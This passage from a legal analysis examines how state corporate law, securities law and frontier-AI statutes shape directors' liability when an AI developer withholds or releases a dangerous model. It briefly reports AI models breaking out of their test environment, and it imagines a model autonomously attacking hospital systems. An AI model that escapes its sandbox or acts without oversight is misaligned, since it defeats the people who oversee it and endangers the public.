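Maryland's standard for directors is nearly the same as Washington's, but section 2-405.1, which FindLaw reproduces, adds protections. Courts must presume that any act of a director, including a decision not to act, meets the standard. Directors need not accept or respond to a takeover bid, and need not act solely because of the price on offer. Judges may not apply greater scrutiny to a sale than to any other decision. The section is also the only source of the duties directors owe the company and its shareholders, so judges cannot add a duty like Delaware's *Revlon*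 duty to seek the best price.

In *Shenker v. Laureate Education* (2009), Maryland's highest court had begun to add judge-made duties to those in the state's statute on directors' conduct, and the legislature amended the statute in 2016 to stop it. The same court applied the statutory presumption in *Eastland Food v. Mekhaya* (2023). The law firm Venable (2023) reports that two justices wrote separately that the statute had replaced the older judge-made duties.

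The sale of TravelCenters of America, a truck-stop chain, then tested the rule. The company had agreed to sell itself to BP for $86 a share when a competitor offered $92, about 7% more. The higher bid depended on financing and on the consent of other parties, including a landlord. The board kept the BP deal, and shareholders approved it overwhelmingly. Maryland's intermediate appeals court upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' suit (Nazarian, 2025, *Special Situations Fund III QP, L.P. v. Travel Centers of America Inc*). The directors did not have to hold an auction, take the highest nominal price or ignore a bid's conditions, according to *Maryland Appellate Court Affirms Business Judgment Protection* (Today's General Counsel, 2026).

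A Maryland AI developer could therefore turn down a rich bidder who planned to release a dangerous model, and no judge would ask whether the refusal was a proportionate response to a threat. The directors would still have to believe they were serving the corporation. TravelCenters' board had an ordinary commercial reason for preferring the lower bid, which was more certain to close. Orlinsky and colleagues describe Maryland as more attractive to investors than Nevada because it does not let directors put other groups ahead of shareholders. A Maryland company's charter may let the board consider employees, customers and communities when it judges a takeover, but the founders have to add that clause.

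Maryland also makes directors hard to remove. The boards of certain listed companies can stagger their terms, require a larger majority to remove a director and take sole control of filling vacancies, without a shareholder vote and even if the charter provides otherwise. If the ten directors in the test case did this the day after cancelling the model, investors would need two annual meetings to replace most of them. A board that had released a model recklessly could use the same powers.

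### Pennsylvania: no interest has to come first

Pennsylvania adopted the first constituency statute in 1983. The current version, section 1715 in Justia's *Exercise of powers generally* (2022), lets directors consider the effects of a decision on "any or all groups affected", to whatever extent they think appropriate. They need not treat any group's interest as dominant or controlling, and weighing interests in this way does not breach their duty of care. The section covers listed companies, except those whose boards opted out through a bylaw in 1990 or earlier (Justia, *Alternative provisions*, 2020).

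The statute names shareholders, employees, suppliers, customers, creditors and the communities where the company has offices. Most people a dangerous model might harm are in none of these groups, but the list is illustrative, and directors may also consider "all other pertinent factors". As in Nevada, a shareholder could still argue that the permission applies only to directors seeking the corporation's best interests.

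Under Section 1715, directors responding to a takeover bid may consider the bidder's resources, intentions and past or potential conduct, so they may lawfully refuse a bidder with a poor safety record. If a majority of the disinterested directors approves the board's response, a challenger must prove by clear and convincing evidence that those directors did not act in good faith after a reasonable investigation.

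Only the company, or a shareholder suing on its behalf, can enforce Pennsylvania directors' duties, so people harmed by a released model can't rely on the statute. But the state's exculpation law does not protect recklessness, so directors who rushed out a model after an hour's discussion would be easier to sue for damages there than in Nevada, where even gross negligence is not enough to make directors liable.

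### The test case in the three states

In version A, the pension fund loses in all three states because the directors acted for the company on a considered view of the risk.

In version B, Washington's directors have no statute mentioning the public to rely on, so their minutes make it as hard to claim they were serving the corporation as it would be in Delaware. If the company has an exculpation clause, the fund would have to show intentional misconduct to recover damages. The directors could answer that they acted openly and thought they were doing right. No Washington court appears to have decided such a case, but the directors are probably somewhat safer from damages than Delaware directors and no safer from an order to reconsider.

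Maryland's directors have the same difficulty with the standard itself. But they lose exculpation only for an improper personal benefit or "active and deliberate dishonesty", and directors who wrote down their real reason were not dishonest. The fund would also have to ask the board to sue before it could sue. The Supreme Court of Maryland excuses that request only if delay would cause irreparable harm, or if a majority of directors are so conflicted, or so committed to the disputed decision, that they can't respond in good faith. Pennsylvania's directors have the strongest defence of the three boards, because their minutes describe the weighing that section 1715 allows.

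In version C, the two directors who own stakes in a rival are at risk everywhere if they hid those stakes. Hiding them could count as intentional misconduct in Washington, deliberate dishonesty in Maryland and wilful misconduct in Pennsylvania.

### Whether constituency statutes change behaviour

More than thirty states have constituency statutes, which let directors consider the interests of groups other than shareholders. Researchers have used these statutes to test whether legal permission changes what companies do. *The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation* (Flammer and Kacperczyk, 2016) compared companies incorporated in states that adopted a statute with companies incorporated elsewhere, before and after adoption. Many companies operate outside their state of incorporation, so the comparison can separate the effect of the law from that of the local economy. Patents and citations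 per patent both rose by single-digit percentages after adoption. Flammer and Kacperczyk attribute this to more experimentation and more productive employees.

The result is some evidence that the statutes matter, but states often passed them alongside other anti-takeover laws, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry (2018) showed that studies of such laws can go wrong by ignoring related statutes, court rulings and companies' own defences. Patents are also a poor measure of caution, because a company that experiments more might build a dangerous model sooner.

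*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), by Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita, examines whether constituency statutes directly benefit people other than shareholders. It covers the terms of more than a hundred sales of companies to private equity firms over two decades, all under such statutes. These buyers often borrow heavily and cut costs, which can hurt employees and others, and the directors had the legal power to bargain for those groups. The directors obtained gains for shareholders, executives and themselves, but rarely any protection for anyone else, and the few protections they did obtain were practically worthless.

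The study has no comparison group, so it can't show what directors would have done without the statutes, though they could hardly have done less for employees. It also leaves out directors who refused a sale out of concern for employees. Despite these gaps, its finding is more relevant to AI than the patent finding. Patents can enrich shareholders and employees together, whereas protecting workers in a sale usually costs shareholders money, as does cancelling a profitable model in version B. Directors own shares, and shareholders elect them. A constituency statute changes neither incentive, so it mainly helps directors who already want to be careful.

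### California's reach

Most of the large developers operate in California but are incorporated in another state. Section 2115 of California's Corporations Code, which purports to cover some of these companies, would require cumulative voting. Under that system, shareholders can give all their votes to one candidate. In an election for ten seats, an investor with about 9.1% of the votes could be sure of electing one director, who might push for caution or for release. Anthropic's listing took it outside the section, leaving OpenAI as the only large California-based developer within its scope, and Delaware's courts would not apply the section anyway.

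California has also tried to regulate boards based on where a company has its headquarters. A 2018 law required listed companies with their main offices in the state to have women on their boards, even if incorporated in Delaware. A state judge struck it down in 2022 as unequal treatment. That ruling did not settle whether California could require, say, a safety expert on the board of every AI developer based there.

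Access to records has followed the same pattern as section 2115. California gives shareholders the right to inspect the minutes of companies headquartered there. When a shareholder of Juul, a Delaware company based in San Francisco, relied on that right, Laster ruled in 2020 that only Delaware law governed his inspection rights. An Alphabet shareholder therefore can't expect a Delaware judge to let them use California's rule to avoid the limits in SB 21.

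California law gives executives more protection. In *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), the former chief executive of International Rectifier, a Delaware company based in California, claimed that the board had forced him out for objecting to possible wrongdoing. A California appeals court held that such retaliation concerns the public and is not merely an internal affair, so California law applied. A head of safety dismissed for reporting illegal or harmful conduct could make the same argument wherever the company is incorporated, but directors whom the shareholders vote out could not.

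### The claim that follows a company everywhere

Target is a Minnesota corporation, and Minnesota lets directors consider communities and society. Its shareholders were still able to sue over a marketing decision because they did so under federal securities law.

In May 2023 Target put Pride Month merchandise at the front of its stores. Customers boycotted the company, which lost $10 billion of market value between May 18 and May 23 and more than $25 billion by early October. Investors claimed that Target had misled them about the risk. Under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, investors must prove that a company made a materially false or misleading statement with intent to deceive or severe recklessness, that they relied on it when they bought or sold shares, and that it caused their loss. State rules on directors' duties and exculpation are no defence to this claim. SpaceX's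 arbitration clause affects where an investor brings the claim but does not abolish it.

Target replied that it had warned investors. In its 2021 annual report, it said that its positions on social issues could harm its reputation and that negative incidents could lead to boycotts. In *Craig v. Target Corporation* (2024), a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the suit. General warnings may not protect a company that knows of a specific danger, and the investors alleged that Target knew of one because more than 1.5 million people had pledged to boycott it over an earlier dispute in 2016. In the following year's report, Target warned mainly that it might fail to meet its social goals, but the investors alleged that the danger was that pursuing those goals would drive customers away.

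The court also examined Target's statements that a board committee oversaw social and political risks. It reasoned that naming a formal committee leads investors to expect careful review, so the statements could mislead if the committee was not watching for a backlash. It relied on a 1980 case in which a brewer had told shareholders about an audit committee that never formally met.

The court decided only that the claims were plausible if the investors' allegations were true. Other shareholders filed two class actions in early 2025. The Florida Attorney General announced the second, which involved the board that invests the state's pension money. According to Target's *Legal Proceedings*, the Florida court consolidated the two and transferred them to Minnesota in November 2025. The lead investors filed an amended complaint on August 6, 2026, and the case is ongoing, according to the plaintiffs'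 law firm Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check. Law360 (2025) reported that a shareholder also filed a derivative suit in Minnesota in July 2025, accusing the directors of harming the company by going ahead despite the risk.

The same kind of claim could cost the developer in the test case far more than its directors could pay. Suppose it had told investors that its model was on schedule while the board was reading alarming test results. If investors bought 5% of the shares during that time, they paid $25 billion and lost 12% of it, or $3 billion, when the cancellation became public. The company would owe the money, so its remaining shareholders would bear the cost. The pension fund could join the claim only if it had bought shares in that period, because section 10(b) gives no claim to investors who merely held theirs.

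### What a lab should disclose about holding models back

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a half-truth violates the main securities fraud rule but a pure omission, meaning saying nothing, does not. A developer therefore need not publish every evaluation, but once it talks about its safety process or its next model, it has to include the facts that keep those statements from misleading.

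A warning that "safety commitments may affect our results" is close to the general language that failed to end the Target suit. A better warning would be that the company may permanently withhold a finished model after spending billions of dollars on it, and that its revenue forecasts assume the model will be released. It should also explain who can stop a release, whether they may do so to protect the public when that would hurt shareholders, and when the company would release a risky model anyway, for example because a rival had already released one.

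A lab has to update the warning as events change. A federal appeals court ruled against Facebook in 2023 because the company had described the misuse of users' data as something that could happen, when it allegedly knew that the misuse had already happened. By the same logic, a lab that has shelved a model, or has test results that make a delay likely, shouldn't describe delay as a remote possibility. Its directors can't lawfully sell their shares until it announces the news.

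Companies going public need to be more careful, because buyers can sue over a false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The usual protection for forecasts also does not cover an initial public offering.

Labs also face legal risk if they exaggerate their caution. If a lab promised to withhold every model that failed a test and then released one that had failed, investors who relied on the promise when they bought shares could sue after an accident. Separately, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

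The public explanation for a cancellation has to match the reasons recorded in the board's minutes. A version B board that blames "technical problems" may avoid an argument with its shareholders about profit, but people who later buy the stock could sue over the false statement.

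## Boeing and the duty to oversee safety

Directors can also err by releasing a dangerous model. People injured by it can sue the company, but a claim against the directors for running the company badly has to come from the company or from a shareholder on its behalf. In Delaware, a shareholder usually bases that claim on the oversight duty.

### From price-fixing to ice cream

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Allis-Chalmers, a machinery maker whose employees had fixed prices, did not need a system for uncovering wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. Chancellor William Allen read that ruling narrowly in 1996, when reviewing a settlement with the directors of Caremark, a health care company accused of paying for patient referrals. He wrote that a board must try in good faith to have a reporting system that brings serious problems to its attention in time. But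 directors would be liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, and he called such a claim possibly the hardest in corporate law to win. He thought this difficulty was good for shareholders because it made capable people more willing to serve on boards.

Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in a case about AmSouth, an Alabama bank. Two men had run a Ponzi scheme through accounts at a Tennessee branch, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly for failing to report suspicious transactions. Holland (2006) explained in *Stone v. Ritter* that directors breach the oversight duty if they set up no reporting system at all, or consciously fail to monitor the one they have. Either way, the shareholder has to show that the directors knew they weren't doing their job.

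Regulators had found AmSouth's anti-money-laundering programme inadequate, but the bank had a nineteen-person compliance department whose head presented to the board every year. That was enough to defeat the suit. Holland wrote that the shareholders were treating a bad outcome as proof of bad faith. He also classed the oversight duty as part of the duty of loyalty, so exculpation clauses, which cover only carelessness, don't protect directors who breach it.

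Directors had more to fear after the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, a privately held ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. It recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its staff, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to pass on warnings. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard about them.

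Blue Bell replied that it had followed federal food rules and that managers regularly told the board about operations. The court thought that neither amounted to board oversight of food safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the central holding, that a judge may infer bad faith if directors made no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation". Food safety was critical at Blue Bell because the company made only ice cream. The case later settled for $60 million.

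### Boeing's first case

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let shareholders sue the directors for failing to set up a system to oversee safety and for ignoring the warning of the first crash. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't discuss the subject regularly. Managers reported on it when they chose to, and mostly as a matter of production and cost. After the first crash, the directors treated the problem largely as one of publicity, and in February 2019 they put off any investigation of their own.

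The parties settled two months later for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. That was roughly a tenth of what Boeing had agreed to pay in criminal penalties and compensation over the crashes. According to Zurn's (2026) ruling in a second case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the settlement also required Boeing to create a board committee on aerospace safety, keep at least three directors with relevant expertise and separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.

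### Boeing's second case

That case began in January 2024, when a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because of poor manufacturing. Three public pension funds obtained board documents and sued again. By then, safety was on the agenda of every board meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The funds used 95 pages of their complaint to list reports that had warned the directors about inexperienced workers, defective parts from suppliers, debris left inside aircraft and false inspection records.

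Zurn dismissed the suit on August 13, 2026. She agreed with the defendants that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". The reports described general risks that managers were trying to reduce, and a board that receives many such reports is doing what the duty requires. Even the warnings about inspection records were not enough to sustain the suit, because managers had described the training and new procedures they were introducing, although they had also told the directors that the problem was no better after two years of work.

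Under the ruling, a plaintiff who sues without first making a demand on the board must allege specific facts suggesting that at least half the directors knowingly neglected the duty. A warning counts only if it reached the board and the need to act was so clear that ignoring it implies bad faith. The harm it warned of must also resemble the harm that followed. Zurn disregarded the reports about debris and about retaliation against inspectors because the plaintiffs hadn't connected either to the door plug. An AI board that ignored a warning about biological weapons might therefore escape an oversight claim if the model went on to disable a power grid.

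The dismissal also ended the claims against Boeing's officers. Since 2023, officers of Delaware companies have owed an oversight duty within their own areas of responsibility, but a claim for breaching that duty also belongs to the company, and a board that is not compromised decides whether to bring it.

In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley advise boards to keep records of how they investigate and follow up on warnings. Their firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, defended Boeing's directors, but the advice is sound because the documents the pension funds had obtained to prove their case became the directors' best evidence.

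A few other suits have survived. In 2019 the Court of Chancery let shareholders sue the directors of Clovis Oncology, who had allegedly ignored signs that managers were inflating a cancer drug's trial results in breach of the trial's own rules. In a case over the drug company Teligent, a judge held that a system that lets managers decide whether and when to report on compliance isn't good enough, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. An AI board that relies on its managers' account of safety tests is in a similar position. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, some staff had already noticed suspicious activity. A shareholder's lawyer would want to know whether any rule required those staff to tell a director.

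### Bad bets and broken laws

Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing were all under detailed federal safety rules, but Citigroup's shareholders tried to extend the oversight duty to a purely commercial danger. They sued after the bank lost heavily on subprime mortgages, pointing to falling house prices, rising foreclosures and large losses at other banks. In 2009 Chancellor William Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, holding that these were signs of a bad market but not of misconduct at Citigroup.

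Chandler's reasoning closely fits a decision to release an AI model. Suppose a board puts the chance of a disaster at 3%, releases the model, and the disaster happens. A judge can't tell afterwards whether the directors misjudged the odds or were unlucky, and people who know an outcome tend to think they could have predicted it. He added that directors with special expertise don't face a stricter standard. An AI safety researcher can therefore join a board without taking on extra liability for their expertise, although their understanding of a risk is still evidence of what they knew.

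Some harm from AI will come from criminals who misuse a model, and the courts have also treated crimes by outsiders as a business risk. After hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds, a judge held in 2022 that directors could decide how much to spend on preventing such attacks when no legal rule covers the subject. He said that ignoring a business risk could conceivably amount to bad faith in an extreme case, but he knew of no Delaware decision that had found this.

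Some lawyers think AI triggers the oversight duty by itself. Patrick Meson, corporate counsel at an investment bank, argued in June 2026 that a decision to build or deploy AI is "a Caremark event", because the duty applies to any system central to a company's business. He was writing mainly about companies that buy AI tools, and his argument is stronger for a company whose only product is AI. The board of such a company would be unwise to go without a safety committee and regular safety reports. But his argument establishes only that the board must set up an oversight system and pay attention to it. If the board listens to its safety team and then releases the model for commercial reasons, it has made a business decision, as Citigroup's directors did, unless a law forbids the release.

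### What the frontier AI laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks carried out by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

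SB 53 legally binds developers to their own safety frameworks, though it doesn't prohibit the release of a dangerous model. It also requires large developers to let employees report catastrophic dangers anonymously and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors who receive such a report can't later claim that nobody told them, and a large developer with no such channel has broken the law and given a plaintiff evidence that it had no reporting system.

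New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature rewrote it in 2026 to follow California's text closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version does not, so in New York too, a board's legal duty depends mostly on what its company has promised.

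The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", whether or not they have promised to. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. Delaware law treats an intention to violate "applicable positive law" as bad faith. Nothing in that phrase limits it to American law, but no Delaware court appears to have applied it to the AI Act.

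Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Oversight suits could also pose a much larger threat, because shareholders could cite the same violation to claim the company's whole loss from the directors.

### How a safety law helps a cautious board

Directors can rely on these laws wherever their company is incorporated. Suppose the test-case developer's published framework prohibits releasing any model that can carry out cyberattacks by itself unless certain safeguards work. If the new model has that ability and the safeguards fail, the directors can now record that release would be illegal.

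The record helps even the version B board, which admitted giving up profit for the public's sake. The forecast for the model's first year was $8 billion, 8,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation, so a board that considered only money would release the model and pay the penalty. Delaware directors are not allowed to make that choice, and directors in Nevada and Washington who made it would lose their protection against damages. A judge in any of these states would refuse to order an unlawful release, and the pension fund could hardly call the directors disloyal for obeying the law.

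The protection depends on what the framework commits the company to do. A company that promises only to "consider" its test results can lawfully release nearly anything, so its board gains little from the statute. Most frameworks also call for better safeguards before release rather than permanent cancellation, so the fund could argue that the law required only a delay. The board would then need another reason to cancel the model, such as the cost of making it safe. Congress could also override the state laws, which would return the directors to their legal position before 2026.

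Directors who want to protect a later decision should therefore write a strict framework before they have a profitable model to release. The framework would also bind their successors to some extent. If angry shareholders replaced the board, the new directors could rewrite it, but SB 53 would require them to publish the change and their reasons for it within 30 days.

### The test case reversed

Suppose the same developer, worth $500 billion, has the same model and the same ten directors. The head of safety objects in writing that the model can break into computer networks by itself and that the safeguards have failed. The board releases it anyway. Four months later, with nobody directing it, the model shuts down hospital systems in several states and sixty people die. The shares fall 40%, which costs shareholders $200 billion, including $400 million for the pension fund.

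In Delaware the outcome depends on what the directors knew and what the company had promised. The fund loses if the company's framework left the decision to the board and the minutes show that the directors read the objection, questioned its author and decided that the benefits and the pressure from rivals outweighed the danger. They made a terrible decision, but they considered the warning. The fund would also lose if the company were a public benefit corporation.

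If the objection never reached the board because managers had no duty to pass it on, the fund can rely on *Marchand* and Teligent. It would have a strong claim if the board had no safety committee or regular safety reports. If the board had both and a manager hid the objection, the case would look more like AmSouth's, and the directors would probably escape liability.

The directors face a serious risk of personal liability if the framework prohibited the release and they knew it. The nearest precedent involves Massey Energy, a coal company that lost 29 miners in a 2010 explosion. Its board had allegedly let a dominant chief executive flout mine safety laws to save money, and a Delaware judge thought shareholders could plausibly claim that the company had chosen to profit by breaking the law. On similar facts, the fund could sue on the AI developer's behalf without first asking the board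 to do so, and the directors would lose both exculpation and indemnity.

Even a successful suit would recover little of the loss. If the directors settled for the same amount as Boeing's directors did, the company would get back about 0.12% of the $200 billion, and the fund's 0.2% share of that recovery would be $475,000.

The fund might do better with a claim that the company lied about its safety process. Boeing's shareholders also sued in federal court in Virginia over the company's statements about how its board oversaw safety. Those claims survived a motion to dismiss in December 2024, while the Delaware claims about the oversight itself failed.

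### The same claim in Nevada and Texas

A Nevada director who knowingly broke the company's framework, and so California's statute, would probably be liable for damages. It would be harder for the fund to prove that the director knew, because a listed Nevada company can keep its minutes from shareholders. But after sixty deaths, investigators and the victims' lawyers would probably obtain the documents, and the fund could use whatever became public. Wynn Resorts shareholders got past a motion to dismiss in Nevada in much the same way.

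If no law was broken, an oversight claim is weaker in Nevada than in Delaware. Delaware judges can infer bad faith when a board has no system for reporting the company's most serious danger. A Nevada judge might well conclude that such a board was only grossly negligent, and so not liable.

In Texas, a 3% ownership threshold would still prevent the fund from suing alone, though more institutions might be willing to join it after a 40% fall in the share price. They would have to show much the same wrongdoing as in Nevada, and they might have to start the suit without the minutes. At SpaceX, Musk could also replace any director who wanted the company itself to sue.

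The three states differ less in how they treat a lawful release than their competition for companies suggests. A board that reads the warnings it receives and acts lawfully is very likely to be safe from liability in all three. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) calls the second Boeing ruling particularly significant because other states have been telling companies that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors.

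### Releasing compared with withholding

The table compares the risk that directors would have to pay damages. Every row except the second assumes an ordinary corporation, with an exculpation clause where the state requires one. "Cancelling" means the version B decision, in which the minutes admit that shareholders will lose by it and no safety law requires the board to cancel.

| Domicile | Cancelling for the public's sake | Lawful release after considering the warning | Release the directors knew was illegal |
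| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware | Some risk, because the minutes suggest bad faith | Very low | High |
| Delaware (PBC) | Very low | Very low | High |
| Nevada | Very low | Very low | High if evidence becomes public |
| Texas, with a 3% threshold | Very low | Very low | High only if holders of 3% sue |
| Washington | Low | Very low | High |
| Maryland | Low | Very low | Uncertain, because damages require dishonesty or an improper benefit |
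| Pennsylvania | Very low | Low, but recklessness can bring damages | High |

In all these states except perhaps Maryland, directors face more legal risk for a release they know to be illegal than for a cancellation. In Pennsylvania, the same is true of a lawful release if the board was reckless. The law is most awkward for an ordinary Delaware corporation, where, if no law forbids the release, directors who put the public first and record that reason face more legal risk than directors who release the model for profit after a careful meeting.

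The timing of lawsuits also favors a board that goes ahead with a release despite a warning. Shareholders can sue over a cancellation as soon as the shares fall, but they can bring an oversight suit only after a disaster. If the chance of a disaster is 3%, about 97 out of 100 such releases would not lead to an oversight suit, however little attention the directors had paid to the warning.

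## Moving a company to another state

Directors who dislike their state's rules on releasing or withholding a model can propose moving the company's legal domicile to another state. Its staff, offices and models stay where they are, and its contracts and debts carry over. But the move changes the directors' duties, who can sue them and who can remove them.

### How a Delaware company leaves

A Delaware company usually moves to another state by converting under section 266 of Delaware's corporate statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces. The board passes a resolution approving the conversion and recommends it to shareholders, who can't start the process themselves. Every shareholder, with or without votes, must get at least 20 days' notice of the meeting. If a majority of the outstanding voting shares approve, the company files a certificate of conversion with Delaware's secretary of state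 and stops being a Delaware corporation when the certificate takes effect.

Until August 2022 a conversion needed the consent of every shareholder, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Updating Your Corporate and M&A Documents for 2022 Amendments to the DGCL*. Listed companies that wanted to leave had to merge into a new company formed in the other state. The majority now required is much easier to get, but it can still be hard for a company with many small investors, because shares that nobody votes count against the move. Archer Aviation, which makes electric aircraft, asked its shareholders in June 2026 to approve a move to Texas. LexBlog's *July Reincorporation Update* (2026) reports that the proposal failed, with about 234 million votes in favor and 45 million against. Brokers held another 202 million shares that they could not vote on the proposal.

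A controlling shareholder can often approve the move by written consent, without a shareholder meeting. Samsara, a software company whose two founders held 77% of the votes, moved its incorporation to Nevada this way in May 2026, according to Jetley and Mulford's *DExit Trends*, a running count by the consulting firm Analysis Group.

Shareholders who object may have appraisal rights, which let them ask a judge to set the fair value of their shares and make the company pay it in cash. The 2022 amendments extended these rights to conversions, but with a "market-out" exception, as Bloomberg Law's *Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law in 2022* (2022) notes. The exception generally covers shares that are listed on a national exchange or have more than 2,000 registered holders, according to the statutory text in a filing on CapEdge. The pension fund in the test case would therefore have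 no appraisal rights if its listed developer moved and each share became a share in the converted company. Unless they had waived the right in an investment agreement, holders of 5% of a private developer worth $500 billion could demand about $25 billion in cash, which might be enough to stop the move.

An acquisition can also bring a business under another state's law, as SpaceX's purchase of xAI did. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' liability insurance, notes that Musk completed the deal while both companies were private. A merger of two listed companies under his control would ordinarily have involved an independent committee, outside valuations and a shareholder vote.

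### Which law covers earlier decisions

Under section 266(e), Delaware law still governs matters that arose before the conversion. Suppose a Delaware board approves a model's release in March, the company becomes a Texas corporation in June, and the model causes an accident in September. Delaware law would probably govern the approval, and Texas law the directors' response to any warnings they received after June.

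After a company moves from Delaware to Texas, a shareholder who requests minutes from before the move will probably face Texas's narrower inspection rules. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore sometimes request records before a move takes effect, according to *Legal & litigation risk* (2026), a guide from the SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative at a Texas business school. According to the guide, it is also contested whether an old bylaw sending disputes to Delaware's courts covers a claim that arose before the move but was filed afterwards.

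The 3% threshold raises a similar problem. The shareholder could argue that Delaware law determines who may sue over the March decision. The company could reply that its bylaw bars any shareholder below the threshold from bringing a derivative suit, whenever the decision was made. No court appears to have settled the question.

### *Maffei v. Palkon*

Tripadvisor, the travel website, was a Delaware company based in Massachusetts. Its parent, Liberty TripAdvisor, held about 21% of Tripadvisor's equity but 56% of its votes. Gregory Maffei, who ran the parent, had 43% of the parent's votes, and the defendants accepted for the purposes of the case that he controlled both companies.

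Late in 2022 Tripadvisor's managers proposed a move to Nevada. They told the board that Nevada would charge lower fees and give directors more protection from personal liability, but also that its case law was less developed and that investors might see it as less responsive to them. Liberty TripAdvisor's managers reminded its board that Maffei's group of companies had faced at least eight shareholder suits in Delaware since 2012. Both boards recommended the move, and both companies told shareholders that it would reduce directors' liability.

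The shareholders voted in June 2023. Assuming Maffei and Liberty TripAdvisor voted all their shares in favor, only 5.4% of Tripadvisor's minority shareholders and 30.4% of Liberty TripAdvisor's supported the move. The move passed because of the controller's votes. Two shareholders, Dennis Palkon and Herbert Williamson, had already sued.

In *Palkon v. Maffei* (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the suit. He reasoned that a controller who receives something of value that other shareholders do not must prove the transaction was entirely fair, and that protection from lawsuits has value. In his analogy, an insurer that charges the same premium but adds conditions that make claims harder to win gains at the customer's expense even before anything goes wrong. He thought it would be "piteously naive" to count protection from existing claims as a benefit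 but not protection from future ones.

Laster treated the right to sue as equal to the rights to vote and to receive dividends, since shareholders may need a court to enforce the other two. For the move to be fair, it had to leave shareholders with roughly the equivalent of what they had before, and he suggested measuring any loss by the change in share price after the announcement. But he would not block the move, because money could compensate the shareholders.

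The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him in *Maffei v. Palkon* on February 4, 2025. Justice Karen Valihura agreed that a benefit must be material to trigger entire fairness review, but held that materiality depends heavily on timing. Delaware judges had required proof of fairness when directors or controllers tried to escape claims over past conduct. In one case, directors approved a merger that would have wiped out a suit shareholders were preparing against them. Tripadvisor's shareholders had identified no existing claim that the move would damage and no planned transaction that it would protect. The effect of Nevada law on unspecified future decisions was "too speculative" to count as a material benefit, so the business judgment rule applied.

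Valihura pointed out that boards routinely buy liability insurance and propose exculpation clauses without having to prove that doing so is fair, even though both protect directors from future suits. She also thought judges were badly placed to put a value on a state's whole system of company law, including its courts, precedents, lawyers and method of amending its statutes. Trying to do so would intrude on choices that belong to directors and other states' legislatures.

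Laster is more persuasive on whether reducing the risk of future liability has value. Companies pay for directors' insurance, so the reduction is worth something before anyone sues. The comparison with exculpation clauses is also imperfect, because Nevada's statute excuses some disloyalty, which a Delaware clause can't do. Valihura's stronger argument is that nobody can measure the value reliably. If entire fairness applied, a company with a controlling stockholder might have to spend years litigating a figure that no expert could establish.

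The ruling protects moves made on what Delaware lawyers call a "clear day", when no lawsuit or suspect deal is in sight. In a footnote, Valihura wrote that the standard could differ if directors or controllers had taken material steps towards a particular breach before the move, even if they completed it afterwards. Delaware law might still govern that conduct.

### Tesla and SpaceX

On January 30, 2024, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Court of Chancery cancelled the pay package, worth about $56 billion, that Tesla had granted Musk in 2018. He held only 21.9% of Tesla's shares, but she found that he had controlled the negotiation of his own pay. The defendants therefore had to prove that the deal was fair, and they failed to do so. Musk responded by posting that people should never incorporate in Delaware.

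Musk reincorporated X and the Boring Company in Nevada in 2023, after McCormick ruled against him several times in the fight over his purchase of Twitter. By mid-February 2024 he had also reincorporated SpaceX in Texas and Neuralink in Nevada, according to *Why Elon Musk moved SpaceX incorporation to Texas from Delaware* (Mekelburg, 2024). Moving Tesla required a shareholder vote, which passed on June 13, 2024 with 63% in favor. Neither the Twitter dispute nor the one over his Tesla pay concerned the safety of a product.

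Leaving did not end the Delaware case. McCormick ruled in December 2024 that a second shareholder vote, held at the same meeting, could not restore the pay package, and awarded the plaintiff's lawyers $345 million. The Delaware Supreme Court reinstated the package a year later.

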